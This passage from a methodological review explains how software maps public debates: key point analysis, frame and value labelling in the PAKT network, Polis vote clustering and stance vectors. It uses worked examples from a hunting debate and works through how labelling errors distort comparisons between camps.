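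Extraction starts with a question, such as what the arguments against a project were in a given year. The system retrieves 25 relevant paragraphs, and a language model uses them to write one-sentence arguments with links to their sources. Repeating this for different years, topics and people can produce more than 300 arguments per debate. The arguments are useful as a list, but the system cannot count how many contributors made each one because the model only receives the retrieved paragraphs.

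A second model then checks whether the sources support each argument. In a test on 739 examples, it caught 75% of the bad arguments but also rejected 55% of the good ones. Chenene and colleagues chose this balance because showing a false statement would lose their users' trust. It may suit a company that wants a quick overview. Deliberators would be worse off, because they can follow a link and reject an unsupported argument but cannot notice a sound one that the software has removed.

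In classifying the stance of arguments by particular people or organisations, the system was also more accurate on opposition (F1 of 0.94) than on support (0.63). A map with these errors would show a project's opponents much more accurately than its supporters.

Project teams judged 75% of about 200 arguments relevant or useful. They work for the developer, so the figure does not show whether residents would have recognised their own views. Still, the maps changed how some teams worked. At a solar project in the Montagne de Lure area of southern France, many objections turned out to be about the lack of transparency and public participation rather than solar power itself, so the team put more effort into consultation. Comment F's complaint that nobody asked is a similar objection.

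### Maps from conversations

BCause, a discussion platform from the Open University in Britain, organises debates into issues, positions on each issue, and arguments for and against each position. Originally, users did this organising themselves as they posted. Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023), in *BCause*, compared three versions of this structure with a plain chat in an experiment with 216 paid participants. They report that the structure, together with features that prompted reflection, led to less polarisation and more cohesive discussion. The result may not carry over to software that adds the structure afterwards, since deciding whether one's own post argues for or against something may be part of what helps.

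*BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2025) describes the newer version, which can build the structure automatically from a meeting transcript. A moderator chooses how many positions to extract for each issue, from three to ten, and how many arguments for each position, from one to four, and can adjust the balance between supporting and opposing arguments. These settings are convenient, but they can easily misrepresent a meeting. If participants gave six reasons against a position and one in favour, the map would leave out at least three of the seven, and an even balance would make the discussion look evenly matched.

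Moderators can correct the draft before anyone else uses it. Anastasiou and De Liddo leave measuring its accuracy to future work, so it is unclear how much moderators have to correct. The platform has a better check in Milan, where residents report local problems by messaging a bot. A language model puts each report into a category, and the resident, who knows what they meant, confirms or rejects the choice. A moderator could only judge whether the category fits the words.

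### Key point analysis

Key point analysis matches comments to short statements, called key points, and counts the matches. A list of themes might show that 9% of comments were about transport, whereas a list of key points would show how many wanted more buses. In *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), which introduced the method, an expert wrote the key points without seeing the comments, and only the matching was automatic. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, automated the whole process:

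1. The software picks short, well-written single sentences from the comments as candidate key points.
2. It matches the comments to the candidates and ranks the candidates by number of matches.
3. It removes candidates that are too similar to a higher-ranked one.
4. It matches each comment to the best remaining key point, provided that the score exceeds a threshold.

The choice of candidate key points already favours some contributors. The software rejects sentences that begin with a pronoun, because readers might not know whom the pronoun refers to. It might therefore reject comments D and F, which begin with "My". The writers' testimony could then count only towards a key point taken from someone else's comment.

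Raising the threshold makes the matches more accurate but leaves more comments unmatched. On arguments that people had written for the purpose, with ten key points for each side of a topic, 79% of matches were correct when the software had to match every argument. About 92% were correct when it could leave out the hardest 40%. Accuracy was lower on real comments from a survey that asked residents of Austin, Texas, what they would like to tell the mayor, at 51% and 76% respectively.

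The threshold also determines how finely the software divides opinion. A threshold of 0.856 worked for debate topics, but on most product topics it put around 90% of the comments under a single key point. Bar-Haim and colleagues had to raise it to 0.999 to separate the reviews into different key points.

The top key point in Austin, "Consider a monorail system to help traffic congestion", matched 9% of comments. Neither of its two best matches mentioned a monorail. One was "Traffic flow is terrible!", which human judges accepted as a match. A council that saw only the list of key points could conclude that 9% of respondents wanted a monorail, when most of them may only have been complaining about traffic. Bar-Haim and colleagues noticed the problem and suggested that a person reword the key point and run the matching again.

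They also argue that counts remain useful when many matches are wrong, because a key point matched to 10% of comments with 50% precision still has the support of 5%. This is fair, but correcting for precision can change the order of the key points. The monorail key point matched about 9% of comments, but only 74% of those matches were correct, which reduces its share to 6.7%. The runner-up, "Austin needs better public transportation", matched 8% with 90% correct, so its corrected share is 7.2% and it moves into first place. Neither corrected figure includes comments that should have matched but did not.

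People often disagree about which key point an argument matches. *Key Point Analysis via Contrastive Learning and Extractive Argument Summarization* (2021) describes a standard dataset of 6,515 arguments and 243 key points. The people who labelled it could not agree on a match for 22.8% of the arguments.

In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) checked the test portion of a later version of this dataset. Readers judged that only 68% of the arguments listed under a key point expressed its reasoning, compared with 86% when a language model without special tuning produced the key points and matches. The readers could also remove nearly half of the dataset's key points without losing a distinct idea, compared with about 5% of the model's. Researchers have usually scored new systems by how closely their output resembles the dataset's key points, so they may have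 ranked better maps below worse ones.

The comparison is limited because only one reader judged each of the three topics, and because the 86% would not fall if the model had left out difficult arguments. A shorter list can also be less useful. On compulsory childhood vaccination, the reader merged "necessary to protect others" into "saves lives". But protecting others is the usual reason for making vaccination compulsory rather than just recommending it, so deliberators would want to see it separately.

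### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on how many comments there are and who will check the result:

| | Clustering embeddings | Themes from a language model | Key point analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of collection | Best for very large ones, because small ones give unstable clusters | Works from a handful of comments upwards, usually in batches for large collections | Needs enough comments for points to recur |
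| Computing cost | Lowest, with one embedding per comment | Higher, because the model reads every comment, often twice | Grows with the number of comments times the number of candidate points |
| Repeatability | Same result with the same texts and settings, but new comments can move old ones | Themes can change between runs until someone fixes the list | Good once someone fixes the list of key points |
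| Ease of checking | Hard, because nobody defined what belongs in a cluster | Fairly easy with a clear definition of each theme | Easiest, because the checker asks only whether a comment makes the point |

For a consultation with a few thousand comments, themes from a language model are probably the best starting point. The extra computing is likely to cost less than the time of the people who check the results, and theme definitions make their work quicker. The mapmaker can have the model propose themes several times and compare the lists. A theme that appears in only one run might be a mistake or a rare view that the other runs missed, so somebody should read the comments behind it before deleting it. Clustering is useful as a cheap second check, especially for finding outliers. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024) warns that it is largely unknown how key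 point analysis treats rare opinions, which is a reason not to rely on that method alone.

Whichever method the mapmaker uses, each group should link back to its comments. In *Guided Sensemaking*, Bhatia, Parent and colleagues (2026) propose a design that merges near-duplicate claims while keeping links to every original post. They have not yet tested it, but the principle is sound, because a reader who doubts that two claims are the same can compare the original posts.

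Fixing the list of themes makes the assignments easier to repeat, but the list still depends on the texts that produced it. Shi and Cocarascu drew random samples of 30 to 50 arguments from the same debate about regulating social media. Both of the samples they compare produced key points about freedom of expression and harmful content, but one also produced key points about platforms' accountability and influence on society, while the other produced key points about crime and user data. A mapmaker who uses a model to propose themes from a sample should therefore draw several samples or have the model process all the texts.

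## Labelling frames and values

Mapmakers who want to compare debates or show which principles people appeal to usually add labels from two fixed lists, one of frames and one of values. A list of themes fits only the debate it came from, and it does not show those principles.

### The two standard lists

In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) trace the usual list of frames to a codebook that Amber Boydstun and colleagues wrote for American news about immigration, tobacco and same-sex marriage. Its 15 categories are economic, capacity and resources, morality, fairness and equality, legality, policy prescription, crime and punishment, security and defence, health and safety, quality of life, cultural identity, public opinion, political, external reputation, and other. A careful reader could put Comment D, from the family that eats the animals it shoots,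 under capacity and resources, quality of life or cultural identity.

The usual list of values has 20 categories. Nineteen come from Schwartz's theory, and the twentieth, objectivity, is an appeal to think rationally and without bias.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thought, action), stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power (dominance, resources), face |
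| Conservation | Security (personal, societal), tradition, conformity (rules, interpersonal), humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (caring, dependability), universalism (concern, nature, tolerance, objectivity) |

Schwartz arranges values in a circle, as *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) explains. Neighbouring values express compatible motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. A mapmaker can use the circle to get some idea of which appeals people will find hard to reconcile. The mapmaker can also use it to predict labelling mistakes, because neighbouring values look alike in a short text. For example, "Think of the hunting families" could express benevolence (caring for one's own group) or universalism (wanting justice for everyone).

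### How software assigns the labels

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. It gives each label a probability and assigns every label above a threshold, so one text can get several labels or none. A prompted language model needs no labelled examples. It receives the label definitions and the text, and returns the labels that apply.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, compared the two methods on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, using Schwartz's 19 values. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each value, which counts rare values as much as common ones. The best trained classifier scored 0.31 and the best prompted model 0.24, although the largest prompted model was several hundred times the size of the classifier. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on almost 45,000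 labelled sentences of the same kind, whereas Yeste and Rosso gave the prompted models no examples. They call the prompted models' scores a floor.

They also found that including the whole document in the input helped the trained classifiers but generally made the prompted models slightly worse. Adding two short notes on the relevant values, such as how personal security differs from societal security, raised the prompted models' scores by about 0.02. A note on societal security helped a classifier label one sentence about immigration correctly, but also led it to wrongly add that value to another sentence.

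A prompted model can also explain its choices. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) had a small Llama model work through fixed steps and justify each frame from its definition. Ten annotators rated how logical the explanations were, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5. But they often found an explanation sensible even when they had chosen a different frame. When several labels are defensible, a good explanation is weak evidence that the model chose the best one. The explanations also influenced some annotators' judgement, so people checking a model should write down their own labels before they see its reasons.

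### Frames from the data, and concepts

Generic frames can fit a new country or issue poorly. Daffara and colleagues had two annotators apply them to 300 Brazilian news articles. The annotators never used the "cultural identity" frame and often resorted to broad ones such as "economic". Critics also object that a label like "economic" identifies a text's topic but not what the writer sees as the problem, whom they blame or what they want done.

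Researchers can instead read a sample and write frames for the issue. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, did this for American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two people wrote seven frames, including racial disparities, public health failure and global relations. A language model working from 100 articles proposed 11 frames, which matched five of the seven. Some of these matches were only approximate. The people's "global relations" frame included isolationist arguments, while the model's "global health cooperation" frame was about obstacles to access, so a map made from the model's list could easily have left out isolationist arguments. The same model also produced different results when it labelled articles with each list.

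Models may also miss frames that are not on any list. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), a study of disinformation, asked people and a panel of eight model-based judges to identify recurring stories in groups of texts. In one test, people found 76 groups that told a story outside the known categories, and the panel unanimously recognised only 12 of them. Unanimity is a strict requirement, but the study also suggests that people recognise a story partly because they have met it elsewhere, and the judges had no such individual experience.

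Concepts offer more detail than generic frames without requiring a new list for each issue. Plenz and colleagues took theirs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that links ideas by relations such as cause or purpose. Their software matches each sentence to the most similar link in ConceptNet and takes the two ideas it connects. It then finds the shortest paths between the ideas from different sentences and counts every idea along those paths as a concept of the argument. This method can find ideas that the writer only implied, but also irrelevant ones that happen to lie on a path. A concept also doesn't show whether the writer is for or against it.

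### PAKT

Plenz and colleagues combined all these labels in PAKT, a searchable network of arguments. In its data model, each argument has a premise, a conclusion and a stance, and is linked to frames, values, concepts and its author. An author may belong to several camps, even ones whose positions partly contradict each other. The camps form a community, whose shared beliefs and norms influence which issues people find controversial and which arguments they are willing to make.

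The network contains 24,646 arguments on 140 issues from debate.org, which closed in June 2022. Only 7,001 have an author profile, because people could post anonymously or delete their accounts. Users answered a question with yes or no and then explained why. Plenz and colleagues treated the explanation as the premise and had ChatGPT write a conclusion. A classifier trained on news about immigration, same-sex marriage and marijuana labelled the frames, and the winning system from a 2023 competition labelled the values.

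Across all issues, authors on the left appealed more to objectivity and freedom of action, and authors on the right appealed more to tradition and obeying rules. This result depends on an odd definition of the camps, in which Plenz and colleagues put libertarians on the left, and moderates and progressives on the right.

Only 17 authors in the hunting debate had stated their ideology, so the camps in that case study were supporters and opponents of a ban. According to the labels, 86% of the arguments appealed to nature. The value "universalism: concern" appeared in 71% of supporters' arguments but only 9% of opponents'. The concepts most typical of supporters included "killing", "bullet" and "evil", while those most typical of opponents included "getting food", "fishing" and "meat".

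Generic labels also let Plenz and colleagues search for similar debates. For each issue, they made a table showing how often each frame occurred with each value, then measured the distance between tables. The five issues closest to hunting were all about animals, but four of the next five were about abortion. Plenz and colleagues suggest that the hunting and abortion debates both concern individuals who cannot defend their own rights. That idea is worth investigating, but a classifier that makes the same mistakes on every issue would also make the tables look alike.

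### The check on 99 arguments

Three annotators checked PAKT's output on 99 of the hunting arguments, and Plenz and colleagues used their majority judgement. The annotators accepted 94 of the generated conclusions, but the standard was generous, since 28 of the 94 were generic, like "hunting shouldn't be banned", and 26 left out a central point. PAKT's frame and value labels each scored an F1 of 0.40 when all labels were pooled.

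The software also had to decide which of two arguments was more similar to a third, or call it a tie. It was right 42% of the time for arguments on the same side, and 40% of the time when picking the stronger counterargument from the other side. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. But the annotators declared few ties, so always answering "first" or always answering "second", whichever was right more often, would have scored at least 40% on the first task and 37% on the second.

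The precision and recall that Plenz and colleagues published for each label make it possible to work out how many of the 99 arguments received it:

| Label | Classifier | Majority of annotators | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature (value) | 82 | 41 | 40 |
| Universalism: concern (value) | 42 | 8 | 5 |
| Health and safety (frame) | 42 | 11 | 9 |
| Morality (frame) | 29 | 66 | 26 |
| Capacity and resources (frame) | 12 | 45 | 10 |

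These counts undermine several results of the case study. The 86% for nature is probably about twice what the annotators would have found. PAKT ranked health and safety among the two most frequent frames in the hunting debate, but the annotators saw far more arguments about resources. Deliberators who relied on the map might have asked for evidence on the wrong question. The gap between 71% and 9% depends on a label that most annotators rejected in 37 of 42 cases. One likely reason is that their instructions defined universalism: concern as justice for all people, whereas the case study extended it to animals.

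The frame classifier had scored 0.80 on news articles like those it was trained on. Another version, trained only on examples with less disagreement between annotators, scored 0.90 on its own test data but 0.35 on the hunting arguments. A classifier's high score on other texts is therefore a poor reason to trust it on a new debate.

### Newer models and human readers

PAKT's scores are now mainly of historical interest, and even at the time they partly reflected how hard the task was. Researchers usually measure agreement between readers with kappa, which corrects for chance:

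kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers each mark a frame in 20% of texts at random, they will agree on 68% of them. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so if the readers agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure. PAKT's annotators reached a kappa of only 0.21 for frames and 0.15 for values.

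Other readers have done better. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports good agreement on which Schwartz values appear in a text. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news about measles in Bangladesh, found moderate agreement on whether an item blamed someone, reassured readers or simply informed them. The table sets these results beside those for frames:

| Task | Agreement between readers | Software compared with readers' labels |
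|---|---|---|
| 15 frames, US news (Daffara and colleagues) | Alpha no higher than 0.70 | F1 of 0.68 for a trained classifier, 0.46 for GPT-4o |
| 15 frames, Brazilian news (Daffara and colleagues) | Alpha 0.78 after discussion | F1 of 0.48 for the same classifier, 0.50 for GPT-4o |
| Seven mpox frames (Kunjar and colleagues) | Kappa 0.57, then 0.84 after discussion | F1 of 0.72 and kappa 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4 |
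| Framing of measles news (*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*) | Kappa 0.48 | Kappa 0.89 |
| Schwartz values (*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*) | Kappa 0.75 | Kappa about 0.62 for a system using GPT-4.1 |

In the mpox study, Claude did slightly better than the two readers had done before discussing their disagreements, but the readers did much better than Claude afterwards. Claude also did worse on the frames that the readers had found difficult. Its kappa was 0.95 for racial disparities but 0.42 for epidemic preparedness, a frame that covered both calls for aggressive action and resistance to it.

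The score of 0.89 for measles news is less impressive than it looks, because the two readers had disagreed on 67 of 153 items and a third analyst settled these by applying the written rules. The score therefore mainly shows that the model could follow the rules as that analyst did. The model still missed about 17% of the instances of blame.

A mapmaker today would use newer models than those in the table. These probably score higher where the definitions are clear, but no model can match every reader's labels when readers disagree. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026), in which people labelled how sentences use time, found that one person's set of frames matched another's with an F1 of only 0.40 to 0.44. PAKT's score of 0.40 is similar, so it looks less like a failure of the software.

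Some disagreements between annotators come from mistakes and are not worth preserving. A Portuguese annotator of the Brazilian articles chose the economic frame because they read *bolsas* as the stock exchange, but the Brazilian annotator knew that it meant scholarships. Annotators can find mistakes like this by talking to each other. A real difference in interpretation will usually remain after the discussion, and the map can then show both labels.

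Using another model to check the labels is risky. Singh compared models and prompts for extracting values from deliberation, and the ones a model judge preferred tended to have slightly lower F1 scores against human labels.

### How errors create false differences

Readers of a map often care less about how common a frame is than about whether one camp uses it more. Suppose that a frame occurs in 20% of each camp's texts. In both camps, the classifier wrongly assigns it to 10% of the texts that lack it. It finds 60% of the true cases in the first camp but only 30% in the second, perhaps because people in the second camp express the frame less directly. The map will show:

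First camp: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20

Second camp: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.14

The two camps use the frame equally often, but the map shows 20% for the first camp and 14% for the second. The 20% is correct only by luck, because the classifier missed as many cases in the first camp as it wrongly flagged. The classifier's accuracy, 84% in one camp and 78% in the other, would not reveal this error.

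In general, if p is the true share of texts with the frame, r the share of true cases found and f the share of other texts wrongly marked, the map shows

q = rp + f(1 − p)

A mapmaker who knows r and f can recover the true share:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This gives 20% for both camps, but only if the mapmaker uses separate error rates for each. Using the average r of 0.45 for both would give "corrected" shares of 29% and 11%, widening a false gap of six points to 17. Refusals make correction harder. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), on software that infers people's demographic group from their names, warns that when a model declines to label difficult cases, a single set of error rates cannot correct the resulting bias.

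When error rates are the same in both camps, they shrink the measured difference between them. With r at 0.6 and f at 0.1, true shares of 40% and 20% appear as 30% and 20%, which halves the gap.

Error rates are likely to differ between camps. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) examines how party names in a text can influence a model's labels. The models tested in *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) shifted strong political judgements towards neutral ones, which would distort the map most for the camp that writes more forcefully.

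In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated how labelling errors affect a study's estimates. They invented patient records in which a drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0 on a statistical scale. An annotator who was 85% accurate and made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were both 93.6% accurate, but the one who missed far more side effects among treated patients produced an estimate of 0.37, and the one who missed more among untreated patients produced 1.43. Yang and Wang also had several models relabel Russian state television news. Some models' labels reproduced the original finding that officials tend to get credit for good news, while other models' labels suggested that officials get blamed for bad news.

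*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses with labels from 18 models. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, usually by missing a real difference. On frames and ideology, some set-ups led to a wrong conclusion more than 65% of the time. The models' conclusions were no more reliable when human readers agreed closely with each other. By choosing among the models and a few wordings of the prompt, a researcher who wanted a "significant" difference could find one in 94% of the cases where none existed.

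Correcting the numbers is hard because r is difficult to estimate precisely. If the mapmaker labels 200 random texts from the second camp by hand, only about 40 will contain the frame, so the estimate of r could easily fall anywhere between 16% and 44%. Even if q and f were known exactly, the formula's estimate of the true share could then fall anywhere between 12% and 67%. Counting the frame in the 200 hand-labelled texts gives a much more precise estimate, roughly 14% to 26%.

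Baumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real data. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false differences, but they made researchers miss many more real ones. For a map that compares camps, it makes sense to label a random sample from each by hand and use the software mainly to find examples. Even with 200 texts per camp, a difference of six percentage points could be due to chance.

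### One label, two meanings

Corrections of this kind would not help with the value of nature in the hunting debate. Even a perfect classifier would assign it to comments B and C and others like them. Plenz and colleagues read such arguments and found that supporters of a ban often meant endangered species and ecosystems that people should stop depleting, while opponents often meant a balance that hunters maintain by killing overabundant deer. Both camps appeal to nature, so the label is correct every time, but a chart showing two equal bars would look like agreement.

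The same thing happened with health and safety. Supporters of a ban wrote about the health of animals, and opponents wrote about people who need meat. Daffara and colleagues describe another case from research on immigration, in which liberal texts used the cultural identity frame only slightly more than conservative ones. When the researchers split the frame into cultural diversity as something good and immigration as a threat to national cohesion, the first was associated with liberal texts and the second with conservative ones.

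Some systems record whether a text favours or opposes a value. This would help with tradition, which one writer might defend and another attack, but not with nature, which both camps in the hunting debate favour. They disagree about what nature consists of and what hunting does to it. Labelling concepts captures more of this difference, because "deer culling" and "rare species" would separate B from C. The surest method is for someone to read a sample from each camp under every label that both use, and to write a sentence for each meaning they find. The map could then show "Nature: save threatened species" and "Nature: keep deer numbers in balance".

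The shared label is still worth keeping. Plenz and colleagues used it to suggest a compromise that would ban hunting endangered species but allow sustainable hunting of others. Someone who saw only the two separate meanings might have missed that the camps shared a value.

### Can a text reveal a value?

The writer of comment B says that culling deer protects woodland. They may care deeply about trees, or they may enjoy shooting and have picked a reason that other people would accept. The comment fits either motive. Values are also priorities, and a single comment rarely shows what its writer would give up to protect the woodland. The people who labelled Yeste and Rosso's sentences found no value expressed in about half of them. *Whose Values?* (2025) adds that research on detecting values has assumed that each text has one correct label, although readers interpret texts differently.

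The best reply is that a debate map only has to identify the values a text appeals to, not the values its writer holds. *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics* (2024) makes this distinction for songs, separating the values that listeners perceive from those of the songwriter. Deliberators can weigh the claim about woodland without knowing the motive behind it. Schwartz holds that people express values to win the cooperation of others, so even insincere appeals to values ought to be visible in public argument.

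This reply justifies a statement such as "40 comments appeal to tradition" if readers can agree on what counts as an appeal, but the low agreement on the hunting arguments shows that they sometimes can't. The reply does not justify "hunters value tradition", which is a claim about people, let alone a profile of one contributor. Yeste and Rosso advise against profiling individuals, partly because misclassification can do the most harm to people with minority or contested positions. van der Meer (2025), in *Opinion Diversity through Hybrid Intelligence*, found that language models have a limited ability to interpret the perspectives minorities express, and recommends that people and models share the work.

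Organisers can ask contributors what they value. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023) notes that most research on people's value priorities relies on questionnaires or other direct questions. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants chose and ranked the values behind each of their answers, and a model only had to match their choices to Schwartz's categories. A consultation form could include a similar question. Some people would give a flattering answer, and others would skip the question. But the writer of comment F could say whether the main point was tradition or the right to be asked, which any software, and most readers, would have to guess.

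## Finding camps and points of agreement

A mapmaker can find out where people agree by asking them, usually through votes on short statements. The mapmaker can also use software to guess each person's position from what they wrote, which may be the only option once a consultation has closed.

### How Polis groups voters

Polis, an open-source platform, is the best-known tool for finding camps by asking people their views. An organiser poses a question and usually supplies some statements to start with. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to one another. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who developed the software, explain in their paper *Polis* how it groups participants by their votes.

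It starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Suppose that the writers of the six hunting comments voted as follows, with a question mark where someone never saw the statement:

| Writer | All hunting is cruel | Culling deer protects woodland | Ban trophy hunting | Consult hunting communities first |
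|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 | ? |
| C | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| E | 0 | ? | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +1 | ? | +1 |
| D | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| F | −1 | ? | −1 | +1 |

Polis fills in each missing vote with the average of the votes other people cast on that statement. B gets 0.6 for banning trophy hunting. A gets +1 for consultation, because everyone who saw that statement agreed with it.

The software then turns the table into a flat map using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, then a second direction at right angles to the first. In this example, the first direction runs mainly from "All hunting is cruel" to "Culling deer protects woodland" and captures about 75% of the variation. The consultation statement doesn't affect the map because everyone has the same value for it.

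Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who cast few votes towards the centre. To compensate, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Polis normally leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, a rule not applied in this example.

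Next, an algorithm called k-means sorts people into groups so that each person is close to the centre of their own group. Polis tries two to five groups and chooses the number that separates people most clearly. According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), the maximum is lower in very small conversations, so six voters can form only two groups. The best split puts A, C and E in one group and B, D and F in the other. But E is almost midway between the two groups, and k-means would leave E in the second group if it started from a different guess.

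Finally, Polis scores each statement by how well every group supports it. For each group, it calculates

P = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups:

| Statement | P for A, C, E | P for B, D, F | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult hunting communities first | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ban trophy hunting | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
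| Culling deer protects woodland | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.19 |
| All hunting is cruel | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.12 |

This score uses only the votes people cast, so the agreement Polis filled in for A can affect the groups but not the counts.

Multiplying the groups' estimated agreement rates keeps a large group from outweighing a small one. Suppose one group has 90 members and the other has 10. A statement that all 90 support and all 10 oppose has 90% support overall but scores only 0.08, while a statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.35.

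Polis became famous through a Taiwanese consultation on Uber in 2015. Moderators removed some statements and the software dropped people who had cast few votes, which left 1,238 participants. They fell into one group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. Both groups strongly supported requiring drivers to have liability insurance, which a count of Uber's supporters and opponents would not have shown.

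### What can go wrong with the groups

Most participants in large conversations vote on only a small share of the statements. Gelauff analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the median participant answered 93% of the statements available to them when the list was short, but 15% when the list kept growing. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) tests algorithms on Polis data with 20 votes per person, which covers 65% of a conversation with 31 statements but only about 1% of one with 1,719. If two people each answered 20 of those 1,719 statements at random, they would most likely not have answered any of the same ones. Polis would still place both on the map, based mostly on other people's votes. Grossi objects that filling in missing votes attributes views to people who never expressed them.

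The flat map also loses a lot of information. In the Uber conversation, the first direction captured 22% of the variation and the second 6.2%, so the map left out about 72%. Two people who appear close together on the map may have disagreed about a lot.

The number of groups is even less certain. Polis always looks for at least two, so it will usually divide a public that has no real camps. Each new calculation also starts from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got the same number as Polis in only 70 of 112 conversations. In most of the others, the recalculation found more groups than Polis had reported. Neither answer is necessarily right, and The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion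 groups.

But the number of groups affects which statements count as common ground. If Polis allowed three groups in the hunting example, F would be alone in the third. The score for banning trophy hunting would fall from 0.40 to 0.18, because D's support would no longer offset F's objection. Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis after voting closes. They could try several numbers of groups and report the agreements that appear every time.

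It is also important to check how many people voted. If two people in each of two groups vote on a statement and all four agree with it, it scores 0.56. A statement that 70 out of 100 voters in each group agree with scores 0.48, although the evidence of agreement is much stronger.

Polis also shows some statements more often than others. It favours those that are new, that separate people or that people have agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everyone opposed. Favouring popular statements is a sensible way to look for consensus, but an unpopular statement may get too few votes to show who supports it. A bug gave all statements equal priority from March 2025 to July 2026.

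Grossi describes methods that choose a short list of statements to represent the participants without dividing people into groups. One aims for proportionality, so if a fifth of the participants all support the same statement, they can expect to see it in a list of five. Another tries to include at least one statement that each person supports, for as many people as possible. These methods still have to estimate missing votes, but nobody has to decide how many camps there are.

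### Inferring positions from text

Many debates produce plenty of text but no votes. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare what people wrote. It represents each argument as a "perspectivized stance vector", a list of numbers that records the writer's apparent attitudes to a fixed set of concepts.

They choose the concepts from the same database of everyday knowledge as in PAKT. For each concept, they calculate the share of arguments on each side that evoke it and subtract one share from the other. They keep the concepts with the largest differences in each direction, up to 100 in their main experiments. This picks out what is typical of each side, but a concept that both sides evoke equally often scores zero and will probably drop out, even though the two sides might agree on it.

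A language model, GPT-4o, then reads each argument and judges the writer's attitude to each concept. The answer is +1 for in favour, −1 for against and 0 for neutral. Two writers agree on a concept if they have the same number and it isn't zero. They conflict if one has +1 and the other −1. If either has 0, there is nothing to compare. Plenz and colleagues illustrate this with two arguments about hunting:

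| | Hunting for food | Sustainability | Eating meat | Trophy hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Second writer | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Result | Conflict | Agreement | No comparison | Agreement |

The vectors are (1, 1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 0, −1), so the writers agree on two of the four concepts and conflict on one. Plenz and colleagues suggest a compromise that would ban trophy hunting and reduce other hunting to a sustainable amount. Both writers would presumably accept the ban on trophy hunting. The limit on other hunting is harder to agree on, because the second writer opposes hunting for food and would have to accept some of it.

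The labels often differed from human judgements. GPT-4o's macro-F1 for the three attitudes was 50.2%, and it often labelled neutral attitudes as negative. If it had mislabelled the second writer's neutral view of eating meat in this way, the table would show a second, false conflict. It would also show a false agreement if the model had marked both writers as against a concept that neither had mentioned.

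The researchers also tested whether the vectors could identify the concepts on which writers from opposite sides agreed or disagreed. They compared the vectors with GPT-4o, which was given both arguments and asked to compare them. The best version of the vectors used the model's probabilities for each attitude instead of a single label. It had an AUC of 0.76 for disagreement, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o. Both methods scored 0.62 for agreement, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The vectors also have a practical advantage because they need labels for only the 409 hunting arguments in PAKT, whereas a model that compares arguments directly has to read all 83,436 pairs.

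The same vectors worked much better for predicting whether two arguments were on the same side of a debate, with an AUC of up to 0.88 across 326,836 pairs. They show the division everyone already knows about, but often miss agreement across it, which is what deliberators most want to find.

The figures for attitudes, agreement and disagreement come from a small test of five issues with ten arguments each, and only the hunting arguments had labels from all three annotators. The test used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better. A newer test by Singh doesn't show how much better, because it used small models that were already old. Those models extracted values, conflicts between values and points of consensus from six invented discussions with F1 scores from 0.40 to 0.58, while the two human readers scored only 0.50 against each other.

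While refining the instructions, Singh found that the model often labelled a claim as a point of consensus when only one speaker had made it. A simple safeguard is to require a supporting quotation from at least one person in each camp.

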